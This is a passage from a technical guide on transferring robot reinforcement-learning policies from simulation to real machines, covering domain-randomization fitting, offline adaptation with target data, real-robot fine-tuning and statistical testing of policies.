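where the first Σ is a sum and E_ξ is the average over draws of ξ. In words, they choose the distribution under which the randomized simulator gives the logged transitions the highest probability. They then train a policy on simulators drawn from it. They report that an earlier method based on this likelihood, called DROPO, transferred better than uniform randomization on standard benchmarks without further training.

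The benefit should be clearest when there are many simulators. If the fitted distribution gives the real simulator probability α, the gap is at most C/α, instead of MC, by the averaging argument above. With ten equally likely simulators the limit is 10C, and raising the real one's probability to 0.9 lowers it to about 1.1C.

Fickinger and colleagues prove two main theorems about the fit. The first, weak consistency, is that the fitted mean approaches the real parameters and the covariance approaches zero as the log grows, in the sense that the chance of the fit being off by more than any fixed amount shrinks to zero. The second, strong consistency, is that the fits converge to this limit with probability one. The second theorem requires the log-likelihood to change at a limited rate as μ and Σ change.

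Both theorems assume that the real environment belongs to the simulator family and that the transitions are independent, although the first also holds for some dependent data. They also require every distribution considered to give each logged transition at least some minimum probability. A deterministic simulator usually violates this requirement because real transitions almost never match its predictions exactly, so the engineer must first add a noise model. The first theorem also allows very small probabilities if they are rare enough.

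The assumption most likely to fail with a small log is **identifiability**. It requires that only the distribution concentrated entirely on the real parameters reproduces the real transition probabilities in the states and actions that the log covers. Suppose the log shows only pucks sliding freely to a stop. In the usual friction model, heavy and light pucks slow down at the same rate, so the engineer can estimate the friction coefficient from the log but not the mass. Fickinger and colleagues show that when identifiability fails, the fit approaches the set of distributions that explain the covered data equally well. It may end up anywhere in that set, so the engineer should keep a wide range for any parameter that can't be estimated from the log.

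The spread of the parameter distribution can be unidentifiable even when its mean is clear. Suppose the only parameter is the chance that a push succeeds. A single push succeeds with probability 0.9 whether that chance is fixed at 0.9 or equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.0. The likelihood is the same for both distributions because it is computed separately for each transition, as if the simulator redrew its parameters at every step. But the parameters stay the same from one push to the next, both in a training episode and on the real machine.

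The paper proves only what happens with unlimited data. It gives no finite-sample rate for the fitted parameters or the sim-to-real gap, although its survey of related work describes the contribution as including "finite-sample gap bounds". One step in the proof bounds the error in the average log-likelihood for a finite data log. Bounding the error in the parameters would also require knowing how much the likelihood drops as they move away from their true values, and the paper proves only that this drop is positive. An engineer therefore can't use these results to determine whether 50 transitions are enough or 50,000 are needed.

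The fitted spread is also not a margin of error. In the earlier example of 36 successes in 40 trials, a success probability of exactly 0.9 with no spread is one of the best fits, but the 95% interval runs from 0.76 to 0.97. The training range should be at least as wide as that interval, even if the fitted spread is narrower.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also used target data, but collected a new episode after each policy update. In their test, the target hopper's mass and friction were far from the values that were likely under the starting distribution. After 5 target episodes, the policy could hop for a whole episode without falling, and after 11 it performed well. Ordinary training from scratch would have needed more than 20,000 episodes. But the target was another simulator, and it differed only in the two parameters the method was estimating. They also drew candidate parameters uniformly,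 because draws from that starting distribution would rarely have landed near the true values.

### Signs that the ranges are wrong

Most of these checks need only the simulator and a short log from the real machine.

| Observation | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The policy fails just outside the training ranges, and real data put a parameter at or near the edge | Range too narrow | Widen that range |
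| A policy trained at one setting does much better there than the randomized policy | Range too wide, or no memory | Add memory, then narrow the range if the difference remains |
| Policies trained separately at some settings also fail there | Range includes impossible tasks | Remove those settings if the real machine can't have them |
| Training is unstable with the full ranges but not with smaller ones | Range too wide for the start of training | Begin with small ranges and widen them |
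| Changing a parameter across its range hardly affects the return | Wrong parameter | Fix it at its calibrated value |
| No setting reproduces the logged motion, or slow and fast pushes require different friction coefficients | Missing parameter or missing physics | Add the missing effect, such as delay |

To check whether the parameter ranges cover a real measurement, the engineer can repeat a logged push in 99 randomly drawn simulators and compare how far the puck slides. If the real machine were another draw from the same distribution, its result would be the highest or lowest of the 100 only 2% of the time. If real results from several different kinds of push fall outside the simulated results, that is strong evidence that the parameter ranges are too narrow or that the simulator lacks something. A real result that falls inside is weaker evidence that the ranges are right, since very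 wide ranges would include almost any result.

Randomizing the wrong parameters over wide ranges may still help a little. When Rajeswaran and colleagues randomized friction, damping and inertia but kept the torso mass at 6, the policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when they also randomized the mass. This protection is unreliable, since the puck policy in the opening section failed on the real arm even though its training had randomized the table's friction. Widening the friction range would help only if friction was the main error, which the engineer can test by checking whether any friction coefficient reproduces the arm's logged pushes.

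## Using a small amount of real-world data

When no simulator setting reproduces the real machine's behavior, the learner needs data from that machine. How much it needs depends on which policy collects the data. The policy that did best in the simulator can be a very poor choice for this, even though it is the obvious one.

### A limit on direct transfer

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove this with an environment that works like a combination lock. In a slightly simplified version, the agent can leave at any step and receive a reward of a little over 0.5, or continue and receive nothing yet. If it continues every time, it reaches a final choice between two actions, each giving a reward of 1 with some probability. When the mismatch ε_sim is 0.1, the probabilities are as follows.

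| Environment | Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Real environment, version 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Real environment, version 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The reward for leaving is 0.55 at the start and slightly less at each later step. In the simulator, the final choice is worth only 0.5, so the best policy is to leave at once. In both real versions, the right final action is worth 0.6, so leaving at once loses 0.05. To avoid that loss, the learner has to know which version it is in, and it can find this out only from data on the final choice.

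The simulator's best policy never gets that far. Engineers usually mix in some random actions, but the learner would get there only by randomly picking "continue" at every step. With 20 steps and fully random actions, this happens about once in a million episodes. If only one action in ten is random, it happens about once in 10²⁶ episodes. In general, Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that a learner that collects data this way has an expected loss of at least ε_sim/32 in one of the two versions, unless the number of real episodes grows exponentially with the horizon H.

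The result guarantees only a small loss (0.003 in this example), and it applies only to data from the simulator's best policy plus random actions. A learner that continues on purpose reaches the final choice in every episode, and can then tell the two versions apart with 95% confidence after about 65 tries of one action.

### Transferring policies that explore

The simulated and real locks are identical up to the final choice, so a policy trained in the simulator to reach that choice also reaches it in reality. Wagenmaker and colleagues build a general method on this idea. Getting a robot to touch an object usually takes less precision than completing the task, so exploratory behaviour may survive a mismatch that ruins the task policy. The method has four steps:

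1. For each step h of the episode, train a set of policies in the simulator that together reach every kind of situation possible at that step.
2. In the real environment, run one of these policies up to its step h, and then act at random until the episode ends.
3. Fit Q-values to the real data by regression, working backwards from the last step.
4. Try both the resulting policy and the simulator's best policy in the real environment, and keep the better one.

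The random actions in step 2 are essential. If three actions have identical effects in the simulator, an exploratory policy can cover everything the simulator distinguishes by using only one of them, even though one of the other two may be the best action in reality.

The guarantee for this method assumes low-rank dynamics, which means that d numbers describing the state and action, combined with d numbers describing the next state, give each transition probability. It also assumes reachability: for every direction in the space of these d numbers, some policy in the simulator produces states and actions that vary in that direction, by at least an amount λ. Finally, the functions used in the regression must be able to represent the Bellman updates in both environments. If there are A actions and

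ε_sim ≤ λ / (64dHA³),

the method finds a policy within ε of the best one after about d²H¹⁶/ε⁸ real episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. This number is polynomial in H, while direct transfer with random actions can need exponentially many.

The polynomial formula still gives an impractical number of episodes. For a 20-step lock with d = 4 and ε = 0.1, it gives more than 10³⁰, compared with a million for fully random actions. The formula gives the smaller number only when the horizon exceeds about 150 steps.

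The condition on ε_sim is also very strict. Since λ can't exceed 1/d, any problem with at least two actions and d of at least 2 meets the condition only if the simulation lemma already limits the loss from direct transfer to about H/1000, a thousandth of the maximum return. A loss of that size can still matter in a task whose only reward is a single point for success. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether the condition is necessary. In their test on a lock with ε_sim = 0.5, far above what the condition allows, exploration transfer quickly found the best policy, while the alternatives never found it.

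The puck-pushing experiment from the opening section used a practical version of the method. The researchers trained 15 exploratory policies for 20 million simulated steps, rewarding each for progress on the task and for behaving differently from the others. On the real arm, these policies pushed the puck more often than the task policy did, which gave a standard learner more useful data. The arm learned the task in all six runs with the exploratory policies and in none of six with ordinary fine-tuning.

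Poor exploration may not be the only reason for those six failures. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary fine-tuning can ruin a simulator-trained policy, even one that often comes close to succeeding. The puck experiment didn't separate the effects of poor exploration from damage caused by fine-tuning. The same paper describes a 2025 method by Patrick Yin and colleagues that changes the reward during fine-tuning to steer the robot towards states and actions where real and simulated rewards differ.

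### Learning from a large source log and 5,000 target transitions

Exploration requires a robot that can keep acting, but sometimes the engineer has only a fixed log of target data and a much larger source log from a simulator or another machine. Many studies use a million source transitions and 5,000 target transitions. The puck-pushing arm would record 5,000 transitions in just over ten minutes.

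In the studies below, the "target" is a second simulator with different gravity, friction, joint limits or body shape. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

**Filtering** keeps the source transitions that could also have happened in the target environment. Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, filter region by region, because a simulator may be accurate in some parts of the state space and wrong in others. Their method, LoDADA, works as follows:

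1. Group the target transitions into clusters with similar next states (30 or 50 clusters for most robots). Assign each source transition to the nearest cluster, and drop those that are far from all of them.
2. In each cluster, train a classifier to tell source transitions from target ones.
3. Use its output to estimate the KL divergence between the two. Keep 90% of the source transitions in clusters with a low divergence, 80% in the middle group and 70% where the divergence is high.
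4. Train an offline learner on the remaining data, with more weight on source transitions that resemble target data, and keep the policy close to the actions in the target log.

Suppose a cluster contains 900 source transitions and 100 target transitions. If the classifier gives a source transition a 10% chance of being a target one, it can't distinguish source from target, and the estimated mismatch is zero. If it gives 2%, such transitions are about 5.4 times rarer in the target data than in the source data, and this transition contributes a value of log 5.4, or about 1.7, to the cluster's average.

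The classifier takes states and actions as input, so differences in behaviour also affect its output. If a cautious operator recorded the target log, a hard push in the source data will look like a mismatch even if the physics is the same.

Over 32 tests with altered gravity or friction, LoDADA scored 37.7 on average, compared with 32.7 for the best earlier method and 28.0 for the same learner trained on all the data without filtering. Its gain over the best earlier method was 15.5%, or five points out of 100. The percentage gain was larger for changes in body shape (32.7%) and for errors that varied across the state space (29.3%).

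The method did badly on some large shifts. The hopper scored below 10 when gravity or friction was five times normal, and so did the walker under the stronger gravity. With friction at a tenth of normal, the half-cheetah scored 10 with filtering and 24 without it. Performance was fairly stable with half the target data but dropped more clearly with only 500 to 1,000 transitions.

Filtering by dynamics alone can also keep the wrong data. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for an ordinary hopper using half a million random transitions from that hopper and half a million expert transitions from one with a larger head. An existing dynamics-only filter kept only the random transitions. Filtering by the quality of each action as well kept some of the expert data and raised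 the policy's score from 39 to 67.

In 20 tests with restricted joints, this change raised the total scores of two existing filters by 16.3% and 18.8%. The target logs in those tests contained tens of thousands of transitions or more, so the gains may not hold with only 5,000 transitions. The method also had little useful source data when a random policy had produced it, and scored between 0 and 26 in those tests.

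**Changing the rewards** lets the learner keep all the source data. The usual correction adds

log P_target(s′ | s, a) − log P_source(s′ | s, a)

to the reward of each source transition, with classifiers estimating the difference. If a push makes the puck slide half as often in the target environment, each simulated slide loses log 2, or 0.69, of its reward, so the policy learns not to rely on it. Reweighting, as in the last step of LoDADA, instead changes how strongly each transition affects training.

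The correction didn't help in these tests. DARA, a 2022 method of this kind, averaged 27.7 in the comparison by Xia and colleagues, slightly below the 28.0 of the learner that simply pooled the data. They point out that a single classifier for the whole state space is hard to train on so few target transitions.

*RIFT* (Won, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2026) **generates new data** by learning how good transitions differ from bad ones in the source data and applying that difference to target data. A neural network compresses every transition into a short list of numbers. The algorithm then pairs source transitions in the bottom fifth of rewards with similar ones in the top fifth and fits a linear rule to the differences. It applies this rule to low-reward target transitions and converts the results into synthetic data. For a running robot, the rule might capture how to make the same progress with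 less effort.

In 24 tests with altered gravity or body shape, RIFT scored 54.9 on average, and the best earlier method scored 43.6. The gains were largest on the half-cheetah and hopper, but the earlier method did better in all three tests of a walker with a changed body. With only 500 target transitions, RIFT did worse than the same learner without synthetic data. In all the tests, the robot receives a reward at every step, and a rule based on immediate reward may not work when the reward comes only at the end.

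### How much of the gain comes from the method?

LoDADA and RIFT were both tested on four robots with halved gravity and medium-quality data, so their scores in those tests are roughly comparable. The two middle columns show scores for the same standard offline learner without filtering or synthetic data, as each team ran or reported it.

| Robot | LoDADA | Learner in the LoDADA study | Learner in the RIFT study | RIFT |
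|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 45.0 | 43.7 | 42.0 | 47.3 |
| Hopper | 43.7 | 17.8 | 52.7 | 60.4 |
| Walker | 44.7 | 29.7 | 30.6 | 46.5 |
| Ant | 18.6 | 10.5 | 29.8 | 40.8 |
| Total | 152.0 | 101.7 | 155.1 | 195.0 |

The plain learner in the RIFT study matched LoDADA without treating the source data specially. It drew either half or all of each training batch from target data. Won and colleagues reported whichever setting scored higher in the target environment, and they chose RIFT's setting the same way. Choosing this way requires testing both policies on the real machine, which someone with only logged data can't do.

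RIFT still beat this stronger baseline, with a total score of 451 to 360 across eight tests. But a version that learned its low-to-high rule from target data alone scored 424, so most of the improvement didn't depend on learning the rule from source data. The generated transitions also varied in physical accuracy, and more accurate ones didn't consistently produce better policies.

Before trying a specialized method, an engineer should train a plain reinforcement learner twice, once on target data alone and once on batches split evenly between source and target data. If neither policy is clearly worse than the specialized one, the specialized method isn't worth the work of tuning its extra settings.

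Adapting a policy to logged target data doesn't protect it against later changes. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a hopper policy on full source and target datasets, then restricted the hopper's joints, as wear might. The return fell by 40.9% under a medium restriction and by 72.4% under a severe one. The losses were larger when training used only a tenth of the target data. The paper proposes combining adaptation with worst-case training, using the ordinary Bellman update on target transitions and a robust one on source transitions.

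### Fine-tuning on the real robot

If the robot can keep running, it can collect new data as its policy changes. As and colleagues did more than 100 training runs on three real machines: an arm that lifts a cube using camera images, a four-legged robot that follows speed commands, and a small race car that parks at high speed. They used soft actor-critic, in which a critic network estimates the return from each action and an actor network learns to choose actions with high estimated returns.

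Continuing this training on the real robot can quickly destroy a policy that worked in simulation. The critic has learned returns under simulated physics, so on the real robot it overestimates the value of some actions. The actor shifts towards those actions, which take the robot into states where the critic was trained on even less data and makes larger errors. Updates based on these errors make the policy even worse.

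A simplified analysis shows how to slow this spiral. Suppose each critic update shrinks the critic's error by a factor q, and the actor changes once for every M critic updates. The resulting error in the actor's step is at most

(actor's learning rate) × (actor's sensitivity to the critic) × qᴹ × (critic's initial error).

With q = 0.9, one critic update leaves 90% of the error, while 20 updates leave 12%. With q = 0.99, 20 updates still leave 82%, so when the critic learns slowly, the actor also needs a lower learning rate. The analysis holds only near a point where the critic's updates converge, and a large mismatch may prevent them from converging.

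The recipe that worked on all three robots uses standard components:

- **Keep old data.** At first, half of each training batch comes from the simulator or from earlier real runs. The share then falls to zero, so that the policy ends up learning only from current real data.
- **Warm start.** If the old data are unavailable, run the simulator-trained policy for a while without changing it. As and colleagues collected 5,000 transitions this way on the arm and the legged robot, and 1,250 on the car.
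- **Update the actor slowly.** Make one actor update for every 20 critic updates, with a low learning rate (0.00001). With 1,250 critic updates per episode, the actor changes only 62 times.
- **Restore the whole training state,** including the optimizer's running averages and the slowly changing copy of the critic that supplies its training targets.

Slow actor updates mattered most. When the actor was updated at every step with the same learning rate as the critic, training failed to improve the policy on any of the robots, even after a warm start. The warm start helped the legged robot and the car but made little difference on the arm.

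With the full recipe, the arm often dropped or missed the cube at first but reached an almost perfect success rate in about ten minutes, including resets. Each experiment used three random seeds, and a person had to reset the robot after every episode. The researchers deliberately made the legged robot's task harder by training it in simulation on a third of the usual range of forward speeds. A policy trained on the full range transferred well without any real-world training.

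That full-range policy had trained in 8,192 randomized simulators running in parallel. Another policy, trained in only 128, did about as well in simulation but was less stable on the real robot and earned much less reward there. If each simulator keeps one set of parameters, the difference could arise because more simulators make a close match to the real robot more likely. In the last section's example with four uncertain parameters, one draw in 10,000 came close to the real values. At that rate, the chance that at least one simulator is that close is about 1% with 128 simulators and 56% with 8,192. Adding variety in simulation usually takes far less effort than training longer on the real robot, so it makes sense to do that first.

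### Calibrating the simulator from two seconds of data

Ten minutes of fine-tuning is too long for a robot that breaks down during a job. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (Yu and Liu, 2026) uses the last two seconds of motion (50 steps) to correct the simulator, then improves the policy in the corrected simulator while the robot keeps moving.

Two seconds of real data can be enough because the network that interprets it is trained beforehand in simulation. The researchers simulate a million two-second windows with different masses, friction coefficients, faults and terrains, and train the network to infer these settings from the motion. Given two seconds of motion from the real robot, the network produces a range of plausible settings, and the policy trains across all of them. Training on only the best fit would be risky because many settings could have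 produced the same motion.

The method also allows for errors that no setting can remove. It models the next state as

(simulator's prediction) + (learned correction) + (noise),

and it estimates errors in the robot's terrain map too. Ordinary calibration, including offline domain randomization, makes no such allowance.

Yu and Liu tested it on a four-wheeled robot with a broken front axle, driving a figure-eight course over snow, mud and wet grass. The network correctly inferred that the broken wheel was spinning freely. The success rates below match 7, 14 and 19 successes in 27 runs.

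| Method | Success on rough ground |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the real data alone | 26% |
| Correcting the physical parameters only | 52% |
| Correcting the parameters and the remaining errors | 70% |

The improvement from 26% to 70% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the step from 52% to 70% is a difference of only five runs and could easily be. Better evidence for the learned correction comes from simulation, where Yu and Liu trained in one physics engine and tested in another with a different contact model. Removing the correction lowered the return in all ten settings, although the drop ranged from large on a four-legged robot to tiny on a humanoid.

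The network can recognize only the kinds of fault it was trained on. The designers have to choose these faults in advance (up to two broken wheels, for example), just as they choose the ranges for domain randomization.

### What to do with the data you have

The best use of real data depends on how much there is and whether the robot can collect more. The times are for the puck-pushing arm at eight transitions per second.

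| Real transitions | Collection time | Sensible first step |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Train across thousands of randomized simulators, with memory if the best action depends on hidden parameters |
| A few dozen | About 5 seconds | Use them to narrow the ranges of a few shared parameters, then retrain in simulation |
| A few thousand, fixed log | About 10 minutes | Calibrate the simulator, then compare its policy with a plain offline learner that draws at least half of each batch from the log |
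| A few thousand, robot available | About 10 minutes | Fine-tune with old data, a warm start and slow actor updates |
| 100,000 or more | 3.5 hours or more | Keep fine-tuning and phase out the simulator's data |

A few dozen transitions are too few to train a policy, but they can narrow the range of plausible values for a parameter that is the same in all of them, such as friction, if the robot's pushes reveal its effect. A few seconds of deliberately varied pushes can provide more information about that parameter than several minutes of the robot's normal routine.

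If fine-tuning fails, the engineer can use the reward curve to help decide what to change. When the policy starts reasonably well and then collapses, the critic is the likely cause, and the remedy is to keep more old data and update the actor less often. When the reward stays near zero from the start, the robot probably never reaches the states that matter. Slower updates won't fix that, so the engineer should go back to the simulator and train policies that explore.

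## Testing a policy before relying on it

A high training return doesn't show that a policy is good enough to use, since some of the failures in the section on adversaries came with excellent training curves. After training and any adaptation, the policy needs both simulated tests, which can cover many possible differences between simulator and reality, and real trials, which include whatever the simulator leaves out.

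### A test procedure

1. Freeze the policy, along with everything that affects its behaviour. *Physical AI* points out that changing the control rate or the length of the observation history changes the system under test.
2. Write down what counts as success, and any safety limits, before the first test.
3. List the shifts that could plausibly occur. For most robots these include changes in physics, sensor errors, errors in carrying out commands, delays, and changes in the scene or the goal.
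4. Vary each quantity separately, in steps and in both directions, until the policy fails or the shift is no longer plausible.
5. Combine the shifts, since a real machine can be heavier, slower and more worn at the same time.
6. Report the nominal score next to every shifted score.
7. Run trials on the real machine.

For the puck-pushing arm, an engineer might vary five quantities: table friction, puck mass, motor strength, delay and sensor offset. Changing one quantity at a time, with four levels in each direction, gives 40 settings. Adding the 32 combinations in which all five are at an extreme makes 72. Running 100 episodes per setting would take 25 hours of motion. A thousand simulators running in parallel at real-time speed would finish in 90 seconds, while the real arm would need 25 hours plus time for resets.

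Testing in steps shows where a policy starts to fail. *ROBOGATE* (2026) tested a simulated Franka robot arm this way in about 20,000 trials. Success fell below 50% when the friction coefficient dropped below 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.55. The corresponding threshold for mass was 0.42 kg, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.75 kg. Such a wide interval after so many trials suggests that the effect of mass depends on the other settings, so a single mass limit would be misleading.

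The nominal score matters because a poor policy can keep a larger share of its performance under a shift than a better policy does. A policy that scores 40 normally and 38 under a shift keeps 95% of its score. One that drops from 100 to 80 keeps only 80%, but it scores higher in both conditions.

The number of trials needed depends on the claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, calculates that 40 trials per shift are enough to rank roughly which shifts hurt most. Showing that a particular shift lowers success takes about 101 trials with the shift and 101 without it.

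### What RobustRLlib found

Robust methods are hard to compare using the results in their own papers. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Gymnasium* that researchers often test them in one-off environments that may suit the proposed algorithm too well. Their benchmark has more than 60 tasks in which random noise, an adversary or a change in physics can disturb the policy's observations, its actions or the environment. The earlier Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS, 2024) focuses on continuous control with changed dynamics.

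*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones, many more than either benchmark. The robust ones include the 2017 adversarial method, robust fitted Q-iteration, RAMBO and domain randomization. In the standard control tasks, the researchers trained each algorithm with five random seeds, froze the policies and ran 20 episodes per test setting. Of the 273 settings, 220 changed one quantity at a time in walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks, 44 covered different kinds of shift on the hopper, and 9 tested combined shifts. A score of 0 roughly matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert or another fixed reference.

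In the 220 single-change settings, the 14 robust methods tested scored an average of 10.3 points higher than the 6 standard ones under the mildest shifts and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. Both groups' scores fell as the shifts grew. For the walking robots, the four levels of shift were changes of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in gravity, body shape or motor strength.

These averages overstate what the robust parts of the methods add, because some robust methods build on better standard algorithms than others. The first column below compares robust methods with the standard algorithms they extend, where a matching one exists, and gives 95% intervals. The second compares them with the average of all six standard algorithms.

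| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the standard average |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed objective or inputs | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, changed environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed objective or inputs | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, generated futures | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

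The methods in the last row have the best results in the second column mostly because they all extend the same strong offline learner. Each figure in the first column is based on only one to three methods. In the top row, two of the three methods trained for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm trained for 2 million, so longer training may explain part of that row's gain.

The kind of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it performed best. Among online methods on the hopper, soft actor-critic with domain randomization performed best under changed dynamics, as expected, but also under delays. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that falsifies sensor readings, performed best under sensor errors but also under altered commands. Among offline methods, the best performer varied with the kind of shift. A method designed for one kind of shift may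 therefore be worth testing on others.

Chen and colleagues label the domain-randomized method "DR-SAC". Cui and colleagues use the same name for a different method, Distributionally Robust Soft Actor-Critic, which the library doesn't include, so the results are not evidence for or against it.

### Combined shifts, safety and vision

The researchers also tested their strongest online and offline methods, ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, under several shifts at once. In the hopper task, they varied friction, mass and motor strength, shoved the torso, added noise to the commands and delayed them by one or two steps. In the other task, an arm pushed an object towards a goal. Both methods fell below half their nominal score.

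Changes in dynamics lowered scores the most in both tasks. For the hopper, the next most harmful shift was a delay of only 8 or 16 milliseconds, which lowered its score by about two thirds. For the arm, the next most harmful shift was a 25 cm change in the goal's position, which lowered its score by about a quarter.

Such rankings depend on how widely each quantity varies. In the pushing task, the masses of the arm's links ranged from 0.03 to 32 times normal and the joint damping from 0.02 to 1,800 times. A collapse is unsurprising there because neither method had trained with altered physics. The hopper result is more worrying because its ranges were realistic, with masses between 0.81 and 1.17 times normal.

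A policy can also score well on its task and still be unsafe. In another test, two policies for a simulated arm each opened a drawer in about 99.6% of episodes under physics outside the training ranges. The arm accumulated penalties at its joint limits, and each episode had a maximum allowed total. The policy trained with ordinary domain randomization stayed within that maximum in 0% of episodes. The policy trained with SPiDR, which limits the total and penalizes uncertainty about safety, did so in 84%.

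The first policy's training objective didn't include the cost, so this is a poor comparison of the algorithms. Still, someone who tested only whether the drawer opened would have rated the two policies as equal. Even the safer policy exceeded the budget in about one episode in six. These results come from three training seeds.

The last test used a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one to control two robot arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest levels tested, it kept 95% of its nominal performance under changed gravity but only 33% when the images were blurred. The amount of change in the images was a poor guide to how much performance fell. The blur altered the images by 13%, while a brightness change altered them about seven times as much and had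 almost no effect on performance.

The score in this test measured how closely the joints followed a recorded demonstration, not whether the arms inserted the battery. Changed gravity could make the arms drop the battery without affecting this score much, so the test can't show that physical shifts are harmless.

### Testing on the shifts used in training

Some of RobustRLlib's tests overlapped with training. On the hopper, half-cheetah and walker, the domain-randomized soft actor-critic trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal, and the mildest test level used exactly 0.9 and 1.1. The overlap affects 18 of the 29 mildest settings for online methods. Most of the other robust methods didn't train on varied physics, so the overlap can explain only part of the 10.3-point advantage. But it makes the drop to 5.1 points harder to interpret, because the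 stronger shifts also took this method outside its training range.

Tests inside the training range are still useful, because they show whether training worked for the environments the designer had in mind. Tests outside it show what happens if the designer chose the wrong range. An engineer should report the two separately. RobustRLlib's tests of a simulated humanoid allow this because they include settings outside the training range. The randomized policies were trained with friction coefficients of at least 0.2, body masses up to 1.3 times normal, and delays up to 60 milliseconds. The hardest test settings were a friction coefficient of 0.1, body masses 1.5 times normal, and delays of 80 milliseconds.

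Test results also become too optimistic when an engineer uses them to choose the radius, the adversary's force or the best of several training runs. Suppose ten policies all have a true success rate of 80%, and each gets 20 test episodes. The best of the ten will score about 93% on average, by luck. The engineer can avoid this by dividing the shifts into three groups, one for training, one for choosing settings and one for a final test that is run only once. The last group should include a kind of shift that training couldn't produce, such as delay for a policy trained with varied masses.

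The same problem arises with what the test measures. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* warns that a policy can learn to do well on a measure in its reward without having the property the measure stands for. The final test should therefore include at least one measure that was not used in training, as with the joint-limit cost for the first drawer policy.

### How little a few real trials show

Suppose a robot succeeds in all six real trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of six successes in a row is p⁶, which is about 5% when p = 0.61. At 95% one-sided confidence, the result is compatible with a robot that fails almost four times in ten. In general, n trials without a failure give a lower bound of 0.05^(1/n) on the success rate at this confidence level.

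| Trials, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 61% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Showing a 99% success rate takes 299 trials with no failures, or 473 with one failure. The puck-pushing arm would need just over an hour for 299 episodes, not counting resets. Its six successes in six, described in the last section, came from separate training runs, so the 61% bound there applies to the chance that the training method produces a working policy, not to the reliability of any one policy.

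The bound takes more calculation when some trials fail. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) provides free code for computing a tighter lower bound than the standard Clopper–Pearson method gives. For 38 successes in 50 trials, a 76% success rate, the code gives a lower bound of about 64%.

All these bounds assume independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous session. Fifty trials on one table in one afternoon reveal little about other tables, so it's better to spread the trials over different days, objects and, if possible, machines.

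Many researchers run too few trials to support strong conclusions. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition, with no confidence intervals. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends about 100 trials to estimate a success rate to within 10 percentage points.

Comparing two policies takes fewer trials per policy if each trial of one is paired with a trial of the other from the same starting position. Only pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. If we assume that the policies disagree in 30% of pairs, a 20-point difference in success rate means that the better one wins 25% of pairs and the worse one wins 5%. Detecting this difference with 80% probability takes 57 pairs. The survey also recommends alternating the policies within a session and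 hiding from the scorer which policy is running. According to the survey, no one has yet run its full protocol.

Scoring partial progress can save many trials. In one comparison that the survey describes, 18 graded trials established a difference that took 80 trials to establish when each was scored only as a success or failure. Statistical tests designed for repeated checking save further trials by letting the engineer stop early. With an ordinary test, stopping as soon as the difference looks convincing makes a false result more likely.

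### Combining real trials with simulated ones

Simulated trials can reduce the number of real ones needed, even when the simulator is biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, propose a method called SureSim:

1. Draw test situations at random from those the robot will face.
2. Run some of them both on the real robot and in a matching simulation.
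3. Run many more in simulation only.
4. Take the average simulated score and add the average difference between real and simulated scores in the matched pairs.

One experiment took a policy that had learned from demonstrations to pick up a toy tomato and tested it on other objects. In 60 matched pairs, the average score was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, a difference of 0.058. This difference measures the simulator's bias, so the simplest version of the method adds it to the average over another 700 simulated objects, 0.174, which gives an estimate of 0.232 for the real average.

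The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid for small samples. At 90% confidence, the interval's average width in this experiment was 0.16, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. The simulations reduced the number of real trials needed for an interval this narrow by over 25%. More simulation helps only up to a point, because the uncertainty in the average difference depends on the number of matched pairs.

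A simulator stops helping when the difference between real and simulated scores varies more from trial to trial than the real scores do. The table shows three of the experiments. The last two used π₀, a general-purpose robot policy fine-tuned on seven objects.

| Test | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
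| Tomato policy, other objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last row, the average real score was 0.98, so the simulator had little variation to predict. If real and simulated scores have equal variance, the difference between them varies less than the real scores only when their correlation is above 0.5. A constant bias does no harm, so a simulator that always scores 0.2 too low would still give a perfect correction. A simulator with the right average would be useless if its individual results were unrelated to the real ones.

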